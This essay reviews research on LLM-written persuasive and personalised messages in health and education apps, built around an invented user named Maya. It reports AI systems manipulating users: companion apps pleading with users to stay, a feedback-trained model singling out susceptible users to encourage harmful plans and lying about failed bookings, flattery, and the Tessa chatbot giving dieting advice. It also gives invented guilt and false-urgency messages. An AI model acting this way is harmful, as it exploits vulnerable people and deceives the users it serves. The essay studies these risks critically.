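Hackenburg and colleagues' small figure is the better guide to changes of belief, because their sample was much larger and they compared personalised models with capable unpersonalised ones. It also agrees with the small average effect of tailoring in the print-era research. But it may be somewhat too low for one-way messages. In a conversation, a model that starts with no information about someone can learn about them from their replies, while a model writing Maya a single notification has only the data it starts with.

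Personal information can change which advice is right, as well as how convincing it sounds, but neither side measured the benefit of more suitable advice. Maya's remark about lunch is a reason to recommend food before a walk, and a message that does so is better for her even if it persuades her no more than a template would.

### LLMs against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of experiments comparing LLMs with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. Most of these were about policy, and participants again rated their agreement on a 100-point scale.

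The LLMs changed opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, and the researchers paid them to prepare. After further coaching, including practice against the LLM that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

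The LLM's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Normally it sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the LLM did no better than the coached debaters. The debaters still moved opinion by 9.7 points, so a slow, brief LLM is far from harmless. But Maya's notification has room for perhaps two or three claims, and the LLM's advantage depends on having room for dozens.

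In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatting with an LLM was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, which implies that the written message alone moved opinion by about seven points. A one-way notification is even shorter and would probably do less, at least between strangers. According to the 2026 paper, its persuaders and participants did not know each other, and messages from a friend or a doctor can be unusually effective. A text sent in the name of Maya's own clinic would benefit from some of the same trust.

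Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation (r = 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Whether a recipient finds a message convincing is therefore not a useful check on its accuracy.

In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an LLM or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the LLM raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. This change in behaviour is large relative to the sum, but it involved a single decision, made within minutes, about money that participants had only just received.

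The effect on donations also did not last. When the researchers offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the LLM or the canvassers. The effect on opinions persisted slightly more. Among people resurveyed after five to ten months, the LLMs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

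### From a better attitude to more steps

Health programmes need people to act repeatedly, often when they would rather not. *Bloom* is one of the few projects to compare an LLM-based health app with the same app without the LLM. For four weeks, 54 people used an iPhone app to plan and track exercise. Both versions had weekly plans, reminders and a lock-screen garden that grew as the user made progress. In one group, an LLM coach called Beebo also chatted with users, adjusted their plans and wrote their notifications. The control group had template notifications and no coach.

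Both groups became more active than in the three months before the study, and the number of people who managed the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week doubled. The group with the LLM showed no clear advantage. Every participant had some version of the app, so it's also unclear whether the app caused the increase. Joining a study and getting paid for it may have been enough to make people more active.

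The groups did differ in how people felt. Participants with Beebo reported stronger beliefs that their activity was doing them good, enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves about missed sessions. They spent over five times as long in the app, although most credited the plans, garden and notifications rather than the chat with keeping them on track. One felt that the coach was "talking me out of doing the work" by offering easier options.

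The researchers suggest that these changes in attitude may lead to longer-term changes in behaviour, but four weeks is too short to tell. They did not run significance tests on the survey answers, and they acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect a small or moderate difference in activity. *Bloom* therefore does not show whether the LLM had a modest effect on exercise or none.

The other two studies with objective measurements in Silacci and colleagues' review are no more decisive. One divided 66 people among a humorous chatbot, a serious one and a control group. Those with the humorous chatbot took more steps than either of the other groups, while the serious chatbot made no difference. Silacci and colleagues ran the other study themselves, with 280 young adults. Participants formed a stronger working relationship with an AI exercise partner than with a human one, but the AI partner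 did not increase their steps compared with the control group, and one version did worse than the human partner. Liking the sender, like liking the message, is apparently not enough to make people walk more, though more than half of the participants in this study dropped out.

Complete programmes have produced larger effects. Mantena and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which digital programmes with personalised feedback and notifications added an average of 1,850 steps a day. In the much bigger *NudgeRank* deployment, where the nudges were the main addition, the difference was about 180. Tracking, goals and the decision to sign up probably account for a good part of the higher figure, so it is a poor estimate of what a better-written message would add.

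### Enrolment and financial aid

Some behavioural outcomes in education are easy to count, such as whether a student enrols. Some students who have accepted a university place never arrive, often because they miss a form or a deadline over the summer. Page and Gehlbach (2017), in *How an Artificially Intelligent Virtual Assistant Helps Students Navigate the Road to College*, tested a chatbot at Georgia State University that texted incoming students about the tasks each student still had to complete and answered their questions. Among students who had committed to the university, those with access to the chatbot were 3.3 percentage points more likely to enrol on time.

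Bird, Castleman and colleagues (2021), in *Nudging at scale*, tried to reproduce earlier local successes with much larger campaigns. In two randomised trials, one national and one in a single state, they encouraged more than 800,000 students to apply for financial aid. The campaigns had no effect on how many received aid or enrolled in college, overall or in any subgroup examined. Changing the wording, timing or means of delivery did not help, and neither did offering individual advice.

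The two programmes differed in too many ways for a clean comparison, but there is a possible explanation for their different results. Georgia State wrote to students who had already chosen it, about tasks its records showed were unfinished. The larger campaigns sent general reminders to apply for aid, which many students had already heard and which came from senders they may not have known. If this explains the difference, personalisation helped by identifying what each student still had to do, and better prose would not have made the larger campaigns effective. Both programmes predate LLM-written outreach, so they can't show what generated text would add.

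### Small averages, many people

An average effect can be too small for any one person to notice and still matter across a population. In *NudgeRank*, an average gain of 180 steps a day across nearly 85,000 users adds up to about 15 million steps a day. It is less clear whether this improves anyone's health, since the increase is well short of the 500 steps that Mantena and colleagues describe as modest but beneficial.

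The effect of persuasive messages does not grow in proportion to their number. Daily messages might build on each other, only maintain the first change, or lose their effect as the recipient stops reading them. The persuasion experiments measured how quickly the effect of a single conversation fades, but their participants did not get a new message every morning. Some participants in *Bloom* did, and a few complained that the coach kept repeating itself.

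Rare harms add up predictably when an app sends many messages. If one message in 10,000 pushes its recipient into doing something dangerous, an app that sends 100,000 people a message each day would cause ten such incidents a day, or 3,650 a year. In a trial with a few hundred participants, researchers would probably see few or none, and the average result would look the same as if the messages were safe.

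An average can also hide losses among some people. If the mean rises by 180 steps, everyone may have walked 180 more, or nine people in ten may have walked 220 more while the tenth, put off by the messages, walked 180 fewer. To tell which happened, researchers have to know in advance which groups to look at and recruit enough people from each. If one person in 20 has a relevant vulnerability, a trial the size of *Bloom* will include about three such people across both groups.

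Studies that compared groups have sometimes found large differences between them. In the health and public policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to commit money or agree to a further step, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. In the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the LLMs' persuasive lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Neither team set out to study people with an eating disorder, depression or a history of self-harm. Participants in the exercise studies that Silacci and colleagues reviewed were mostly healthy adults comfortable with technology.

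Harm to some users can go unnoticed because of the outcome a trial measures. If Maya skips lunch, reads the message praising her dedication and walks another 3,000 steps, a trial that measures steps will count her as a success.

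## How encouragement can become manipulation

A message that gets Maya to walk further can still treat her unfairly. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever a message manipulates someone, from outcome harm, which occurs when the person also believes or does something against their own interests as a result. The EU's ban on manipulative AI covers only practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Making Maya feel guilty so that she goes for a pleasant walk is a process harm, even though it does her no significant harm of the kind the ban requires.

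Walking apps and homework reminders can become manipulative, though few of the people who build them intend it. The manipulation can come from a goal the recipient doesn't know about, the model's wording, the measure the system learns from, or the combined effect of many messages.

### Goals the recipient does not know

Suppose a university has an LLM write supportive messages to first-year students and also instructs it to keep as many of them enrolled as possible. One student writes that he is thinking of leaving. He has until Friday to withdraw without owing the term's fees. The model replies: "Lots of people wobble in week three. Give it until the end of the month and see how you feel!"

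This message is kind and may be good advice. But following it would take the student past the refund deadline, and he doesn't know that the university told the model to retain him. Akbulut and colleagues count persuasion as rational only if the persuader is open about their goals. A reader who knows what the sender stands to gain can discount the advice, as most people do with a salesperson. The university could fix this message by adding that it would like him to stay and that he will owe nothing if he leaves by Friday. A clinic that tells a model to reduce appointments has a similar problem and could fix it in a similar way.

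A hidden goal can also change how the model writes. Akbulut and colleagues simulated conversations about public policy, with another LLM playing the participant. When Gemini was instructed to help the participant reach a decision, 1.9% of its responses contained manipulative cues. The share was 22.3% when it had a hidden instruction to win the participant over to one side, even though it was not told to manipulate. Simulated participants seem to inflate these figures, since the share in the experiments with real people was only 8.8%. The difference is still large enough to suggest that a one-sided goal can lead a model to use manipulative wording.

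Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, show how encouragement can become manipulation in commercial products that earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six such apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 responses from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the responses were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Many of these complained that the user was leaving too soon, some pleaded with the user to stay, and others described physically holding the user back. None of the responses from the sixth app, Flourish, was manipulative. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it had no advertising or paid extras at the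 time.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference to what the apps are designed for. That is plausible, but they tested only one wellness app, Flourish, which they had expected to behave well, and they report only what the apps produced, not the instructions the apps were given. Revenue alone can't explain the difference either, since Chai carries advertising and its rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's. Flourish does show that a friendly conversational app can politely let people leave.

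### Manipulative cues

An LLM can produce manipulative wording even when its goal is open and harmless. Akbulut and colleagues look for eight manipulative cues, which they selected from a taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) with the help of outside experts. The examples below are invented.

| Cue | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes people feel that they have done wrong or hurt someone, sometimes merely by not acting | "Your teacher stayed late for work you never handed in." |
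| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a real danger or makes one up | "The next tablet you miss could be the one that kills you." |
| Othering and maligning | Divides people into "us" and "them", and blames or disparages "them" | "Leave the excuses to the lazy half of the class." |
| Doubt in one's environment | Undermines trust in the people or institutions that someone gets information from | "Your doctor won't tell you this." |
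| Doubt in one's perception | Makes people question their own judgement, abilities or memory | "You only think you're tired." |
| False promises | Offers a reward that the sender can't ensure and that is very unlikely to come | "Finish this module and you can't fail the exam." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pushes people to fit in with the norms of a person, a group or society | "Everyone else has logged a walk today." |
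| False urgency or scarcity | Hurries a decision by stressing a short deadline or a limited supply | "Last chance to save your term!" |

A fair message to Maya might be: "You're at 3,100 steps. Have something to eat first, and if you feel up to it, a 20-minute walk would add about 2,000." Two of the cues would change it like this:

- With guilt: "You made yourself a promise this morning, Maya, and 3,100 steps isn't keeping it. After skipping lunch to stay on track, are you really going to let yourself down now?"
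- With false urgency: "Only three hours left to save your week, Maya! Walk for 20 minutes before 8 p.m. or lose all the progress you've made."

The guilty version implies that if Maya rests, she will have missed the meal for nothing. The urgent version is false, because nothing she has gained from walking disappears at 8 p.m. But a designer could make a version of it true by programming the app to delete her badges at that time. The deadline would then be real, but it would exist only to hurry her. Fact-checking a message therefore does not always reveal manufactured urgency.

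Other cues require judgement too. Telling a patient that stopping a blood thinner can cause a stroke is frightening, but true and relevant. Whether it exaggerates the danger depends on the patient's own risk. Akbulut and colleagues had experts label a small number of difficult examples and compared their labels with those of laypeople and of the LLM that had counted the cues. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored −0.05 with the laypeople and 0.15 with the LLM. A list of cues helps readers know what to look for, but even conscientious readers may disagree about a borderline message.

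The list also leaves out flattery. The message that praised Maya's dedication contains none of the eight cues. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 LLMs affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when a user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reports that this affirmation increased people's trust in the models. A friendly style may make the problem worse. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. Most app teams ask for warmth in their instructions rather than retraining the model, so these figures may not apply to them, but they are still a reason to test what else changes when a team asks for an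 encouraging tone.

### Learning from the wrong measure

Suppose that Maya's app uses Thompson sampling to choose between two messages, and counts a message as a success if the recipient opens it:

- Message A: "You have 4,900 steps to go. A 20-minute walk would add about 2,000."
- Message B: "We need to talk about today, Maya."

Message B conceals its content, so more people open it. Inside, they find a list of the goals they have missed this week. After the app has sent each message 100 times, the invented results are:

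| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Average extra steps per message sent | 400 | 250 |
| Recipients who felt ashamed | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Bandit's estimate of success | Beta(41, 61), mean 0.40 | Beta(61, 41), mean 0.60 |

From here on, the random draw for A will beat the draw for B only about once in 500 rounds, so the app almost always sends B. Over the next 10,000 messages, its users walk about 1.5 million fewer steps than they would have with A, and there are about 1,500 more cases of shame. The team sees the opening rate rise from 50% to 60%. Nobody told the app to shame people, and an engineer would find no fault in the algorithm.

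If the app counted steps instead, it would settle on A. But suppose there is also a message C, which adds 450 steps and makes 20 people in 100 ashamed. An app that learns from steps alone will prefer C to A. The team could subtract a penalty of *p* steps for each case of shame, which gives these scores:

score of A = 400 − 0.05*p*

score of C = 450 − 0.20*p*

The scores are equal when *p* is about 333. So C scores higher unless the team considers one case of shame worse than losing 333 steps, and they can't determine that from data, however much they collect. They would also have to ask recipients whether they felt ashamed, and those who did may be the least likely to answer.

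De Freitas and colleagues found in a set of experiments that manipulative messages can keep people in a conversation for reasons other than enjoyment. They had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who received a neutral farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who read "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. Four other manipulative replies also kept people longer. Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. In three-quarters of the 250 conversations examined that had continued after a manipulative reply, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

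In a later experiment, 1,137 people who read these replies found "one more thing" more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it made them no more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it publicly. An app that learned from how long people stayed would favour this line, and a company that watched only cancellations and complaints would see no reason to remove it. The participants were paid, and a minute and a half of their time was a small loss. More would be at stake if a health app used the same trick on someone who was trying to leave, for example by saying, "Before you turn off reminders, there's something in your results you should see."

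### Training a model on users' approval

A bandit can choose only among the options it has, but developers can also use feedback to train the LLM itself to produce more of what users approved of. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. They had other LLMs play users who gave the model's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained the model on this feedback, collected feedback on the new version, and repeated the process.

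In the therapy setting, simulated users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the model, not very surprisingly, learned within a few rounds to encourage them to go ahead, and even advised them on how to do it. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users susceptible, describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, for example. The other 98% did not reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when it was not told outright that these users were gullible.

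This kind of fault is hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Someone who read 50 of its conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues tried using another LLM to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings and backfired in others. In a travel-booking task, for instance, the filtered model stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking.

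The study demonstrates a mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs. It involved no real users, and its largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers also acknowledge that some of their simulated feedback was unrealistic. The bandit algorithms in the walking study could not have learned to single anyone out in this way, because they pooled everyone's ratings and chose among only four techniques. If an app retrained its LLM on users' taps together with notes like Maya's, the training would reward singling people out and the data would make it possible.

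Later work is mixed on how much training on approval causes flattery in ordinary models. *Position* (2026), which argues for LLMs that serve users' long-term well-being, notes that OpenAI had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering, and blames the pursuit of short-term approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation by measuring sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. The models first learned from example answers and then from data on which of two answers was preferable. Before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

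These findings are compatible with those of Williams and colleagues. Yang and colleagues studied ordinary preference data and measured a general tendency to agree, whereas Williams and colleagues trained on users' own approval and found harm that general tests missed. The two studies imply different precautions for Maya's app. The team could avoid the targeting that Williams and colleagues observed by not retraining the model on users' ratings. This would not remove any tendency to flatter that the model had when the team bought it, so the team would have to test for that separately.

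### Many acceptable messages

Over a month, Maya might receive these four messages among others:

- Day 2: "Great self-control today, Maya."
- Day 9: "You didn't let a busy day throw you off your plan."
- Day 17: "You're at your best when you're strict with yourself."
- Day 26: "Sitting still doesn't suit you. A short walk will feel better."

Most readers would probably approve any one of these messages on its own. Together, they tell a woman who skips meals that strictness is part of who she is. Someone who approved each message on the day it went out would notice this only by also reading the earlier ones.

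*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* separates the effect of a single message from that of the overall mix of messages. Ninety adults described five moments from the past week. For each moment, eight versions of a system based on ChatGPT-4o decided whether to send a message about exercise and, if so, wrote one. Four versions had the participant's personality scores and were meant to match the message to them, for example by using a warmer tone for agreeable people. The participants then rated the 2,345 resulting messages.

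The researchers found no detectable difference on any measure between each participant's ratings of the matched messages and the same participant's ratings of the others. They then compared participants with one another. Matched messages made up between 40% and 57% of what each participant saw, and those with a higher share rated their messages as more personal, appropriate and professional overall. Most ratings of message quality were about 0.4 points higher, on a seven-point scale, in the top quarter of that range than in the bottom quarter.

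Taken at face value, the effect came from repeated exposure rather than from any single message. But each participant saw only about 26 messages on average, so a rise in the share of matched messages from 42% to 55% means only three or four more. People did not rate matched messages higher than the rest, so it is hard to see how a few more could improve their opinion of the whole set. The researchers did not assign the shares at random, so another difference between the participants may explain the pattern. Participants also rated all their messages in a single session rather than receiving them in daily life, so the study could not observe effects building up over weeks. It found more favourable opinions, not harm. The idea that harm accumulates from acceptable messages therefore remains a reasonable concern without much experimental support.

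The closest reported cases involve chat assistants. *Position* cites accounts of people who became delusional while an assistant kept affirming their view of events. Relatives who read the conversations said that users had come to treat ordinary supportive remarks as evidence for their beliefs. These cases are extreme, and nobody knows how common they are. Some forms of manipulation also don't need time to build up. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

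### Whether signing up counts as consent

The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" in a 2017 article of that name. A hypernudge uses data about one person and keeps adjusting as that person responds, unlike a sign recommending the stairs, which is the same for everyone. Yeung doubts that a notice and a request for consent make this legitimate. By June, an app may be doing something very different from what a user agreed to in January, and the user has no practical way to follow the changes.

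*Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. It identifies the deeper harm as the loss of autonomy, which is a person's ability to act for their own reasons. On this view, covert influence can wrong a person even if it improves their health.

Defenders of persuasive apps can also appeal to autonomy. Maya installed the app because she wanted to walk more. People pay trainers to shout at them and ask friends to nag them, and forbidding this for their own good would be patronising. This argument is strong, and it is probably enough to justify ordinary reminders to adults.

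Consent becomes weaker when the app uses methods that the person did not choose. Someone who hires a trainer to get fit has not given the trainer permission to lie about her weight. Similarly, a user who asks an app to help her walk more has not agreed to whatever makes her open the most notifications. The app could obtain more meaningful consent by offering blunt reminders or comparisons with other users as settings, showing an example of each, and letting her switch them off at any time.

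However, openness about methods may not be enough. The people who judged the companion apps' farewells recognised all five manipulative replies as manipulative, yet the same replies had kept participants in the earlier experiment chatting for longer, often out of politeness. An influence can evidently work without being well hidden. Klenk describes online manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless" in the title of a 2022 article. This fits the app that settled on message B, because its designers concealed nothing in particular but took no care over whether the message gave anyone a good reason to walk.

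The consent argument is much weaker for children. A pupil who has missed two assignments did not ask for messages about them. The school chose the system and the goal, perhaps with a parent's permission. That permission can justify reminders, and adults legitimately put pressure on children through deadlines and marks. But children are still learning to weigh reasons, and schools exist partly to teach them how. A system that gets homework done by making a nine-year-old feel guilty works against that purpose.

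A teacher who expresses disappointment to a pupil can see how the child takes it and has to answer to the parents. If an LLM writes the same message and nobody reads it before the child does, no adult has used the judgement the parents were relying on. A 17-year-old who sets her own revision target and chooses her own reminders is in a position much closer to Maya's. The farewell and personality experiments had adult participants, so they can't show how strongly such messages affect children of either age.

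Consent also requires people to know what they are sharing. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, participants filled in a personality questionnaire, but the system used their answers without drawing attention to them. The researchers ask what informed consent would mean if this shaped people's opinions without their noticing. An app may not need a questionnaire, because LLMs can infer psychological traits from what people write. From Maya's notes, a model might guess that she is a perfectionist, or that she is at risk of an eating disorder. She didn't share these conclusions, and she can't correct a guess she doesn't know about.

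The app could use such a guess for or against Maya. If it infers that she is a perfectionist, it could lower her target after a hard day, or it could tell her that people like her don't leave a goal unfinished. One way to tell the difference is to imagine the message with the guess stated openly. "You seem to be hard on yourself, so we've lowered today's target" is still acceptable, but it wouldn't be if it ended with "so we're reminding you that you're behind."

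Asking for permission doesn't fully solve the problem, even when the purpose is to protect the user. If the app requests Maya's permission to take signs of an eating disorder into account, the request reveals that it has detected such signs, perhaps wrongly.

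## Errors and advice that does not suit the recipient

An honest message with a fair goal can still harm its recipient. The LLM may state something false, leave out something the person urgently needs, give sound general advice that is wrong for this person, or choose a bad moment or tone. These problems don't involve manipulation, so a reviewer who looks only for manipulative cues will miss them.

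### Four kinds of fault

The examples in this table are invented.

| Fault | In a health message | In a message to a pupil | What a reader must know to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Twenty minutes of walking will add 6,000 steps." | "You haven't handed in your history essay." (He gave it to the teacher on paper.) | The facts |
| Omission | Praise for staying active, with no advice to get help, after a patient mentions chest pain on the stairs | A reminder of Friday's deadline that doesn't mention extensions, after he writes that he has been ill | What the message ought to contain |
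| Right in general, wrong for this person | "A brisk walk before dinner is a great way to finish your steps!" (Maya has not eaten since breakfast.) | "Try getting up an hour earlier to revise." (He looks after his mother at night.) | The recipient's circumstances |
| Bad timing or tone | A cheerful walking prompt on the day of a funeral | A joke about procrastination an hour after a failed exam | What else is going on |

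False statements get the most attention, partly because they are the easiest errors to check. A reader can compare a claim about an essay with the school's records, for example. Omissions are harder to notice because a message can seem complete without the missing information, such as a warning about chest pain in a message about exercise.

The other faults may also be more common than invented content. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 1.47% of LLM-written clinical summaries contained invented content and 3.45% had clinically significant omissions. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya where an LLM advised the staff. They found invented content in 50 encounters and actively harmful recommendations in 115. They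 judged the LLM's guidance to be in line with local guidelines in all but 14 encounters, so at least 101 encounters must have combined guidance that followed the guidelines with a recommendation that could have hurt the patient. Neither system wrote to patients, so the rates don't carry over to Maya's app, but they suggest that checking messages for accuracy is not enough to make them safe.

Schools and universities that use software to predict which students will fail can introduce errors before the LLM writes anything. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pupils are going to fail a course. The software correctly flags 70 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. The school writes to 160 pupils, 90 of whom would have passed anyway. Someone reading the drafts could not tell which pupils had been wrongly flagged. The wording still matters, because "You're at risk of failing" presents a guess as a fact,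 while "You've missed two assignments, and here's how to catch up" is true of any pupil who has missed two assignments.

### Praise for a skipped lunch

Maya's original message belongs mainly in the third row of the table. Praising someone for keeping to a plan is ordinary coaching and would not harm most users, but Maya's note says she kept to her plan by not eating.

*Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people with eating disorders often experience restriction as progress towards a goal, or as part of who they are, rather than as a symptom. Someone who sees it that way would report a missed meal much as Maya did, as evidence that she was on track. If the app replies with praise, it confirms that view and gives her a small reward for it. She may skip lunch again, and mention it again, because the app praised that part of her note. If Maya was merely busy at lunchtime,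 the praise is probably harmless, but one short note can't show which is the case.

Health apps praised users for eating very little well before LLMs wrote their messages. *Understanding the Role of Healthy Eating and Fitness Mobile Apps* (Honary, Bell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the top 100 such apps on Google's app store. Twenty-one let users set an underweight goal. Eight treated a very low calorie entry the same way as one that met the target, and some of these congratulated the user, as Lose It! did with the message "You made that look easy".

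Eikey (2021), in *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, interviewed 24 women at a US university who had eating disorders and had used these apps. Many felt rewarded when the display turned green to show that they had calories left, and ashamed when it turned red. Some apps warned users who had logged too little food, but many of the women took the warnings as motivation to keep losing weight. Adding a caution to Maya's message might therefore not undo the effect of the praise.

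Twenty of the 24 thought their disorder had begun before they used the apps, so their accounts concern apps making an existing illness worse. Eikey recruited them because they were ill, and the interviews can't show how many ordinary users have the same experience. Larger studies have produced conflicting results. *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology*, a review, describes one study that linked disordered eating to fitness apps but not to calorie tracking, and another that found a clear link with calorie tracking. Either link could arise because people who already worry about their weight are more likely to download such an app. In another study in the review, which followed people through the day, more frequent tracking predicted more restrained eating at the next check on the same day, but not from one day to the next. None of this research isolates the effect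 of a sentence of praise, so the danger to Maya is plausible but has not been measured.

An LLM could in principle do better than a calorie counter, because it can read the note. To test whether LLMs notice implied risk, Wang and colleagues gave three recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. The models received each question alone and with each of 16 invented user profiles. Another LLM then rated every reply for seven kinds of harm, including encouraging disordered behaviour and helping to conceal symptoms. A reply earned two points for each low-risk rating, one for each medium and none for each high, and its safety score was its total as a percentage of the maximum, 14.

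High-risk replies were about twice as common when the question came without a profile. Profiles that openly mentioned an eating disorder, for example by saying that the user was relapsing, raised the safety score by 10 to 14 points. The models could be more careful when told about the illness, but they often failed to infer it. The forum questions were far less subtle than Maya's note. A typical one asked how to lose 20 pounds in a month and used the forum's abbreviation for an ultimate goal weight. A model that misses the risk in such a question seems unlikely to notice it in Maya's "skipped lunch to stay on track".

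Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, found problems even in replies to requests that implied no illness. They wrote 11,712 prompts for three small models released in 2024, and a clinician on the research team reviewed 268 of the replies. She judged up to about 30% of replies to neutral requests unsafe, and 68.2% in risky contexts. One neutral request said that the user wanted to eat well and asked what to eat that day. The models are old, and the rates depend on the strict standard of a single specialist, who was looking for anything that might harm a vulnerable reader. Most readers would have passed many of the same replies as normal healthy-eating advice, so a general reviewer may miss such faults.

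Refusing to discuss food would be a poor solution because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it denies people useful guidance and treats ordinary concerns as signs of illness. The app can give Maya suitable advice without a diagnosis. "Have something to eat first. The steps can wait" is good advice whether she has an eating disorder or had a long meeting.

### The Tessa chatbot

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after it gave dieting advice to a woman who had asked how it helped people with eating disorders.

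The original Tessa delivered a prevention programme of eight conversations to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. Its developers wrote all the replies in advance. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that some of these replies were inappropriate. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones". Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that she could recall feeling confident, and suggested that they work on making her feel that way more often. This closely resembles Maya's case, although Tessa did not use an LLM.

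The team found such faults by reading transcripts after the conversations. Over six months, seven reviewers read as many as 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, spending no more than 60 hours in total. They replaced most of the "Great!" and "Wonderful!" replies with neutral ones. They also used an algorithm that classed each user's comment as positive, negative or unsure, so that Tessa could respond differently to a sad answer. They found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of comments they reviewed after making many of these changes.

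Researchers tested Tessa's programme in a randomised trial with 700 women, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*, a paper about a different chatbot, describes the programme as effective at reducing at-risk women's concerns about their weight and shape.

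In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, upgraded its system. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the upgrade included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could produce replies that nobody had written. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried it in late May 2023. Tessa offered her resources on "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that Tessa advised weekly weigh-ins and the use of skinfold calipers, but also warned against losing weight too fast and suggested consulting a professional.

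This is conventional dieting advice, and Maxwell herself said it might sound benign to the general listener. A fact-checker might well have approved it. It was dangerous because of who was likely to read it, and the accompanying warning did not make it safe.

NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it her screenshots. The two organisations then disagreed about who was responsible. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told the US broadcaster NPR in an email that Cass had never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said that the change was part of NEDA's contract. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson said that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

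Another explanation was that "bad actors" had tricked the chatbot. In a report copied in the AI Incident Database, Thompson said that Cass had noticed unusual activity suggesting an attack, and that NEDA had seen nothing similar among the 5,289 people who had used Tessa. But by Maxwell's account, the chatbot gave the advice in response to an ordinary question and a request for more detail.

An earlier warning came in October 2022, when the director of another eating disorder organisation complained that Tessa was telling people to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Rauws said this text was prewritten. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, said her team had not written it.

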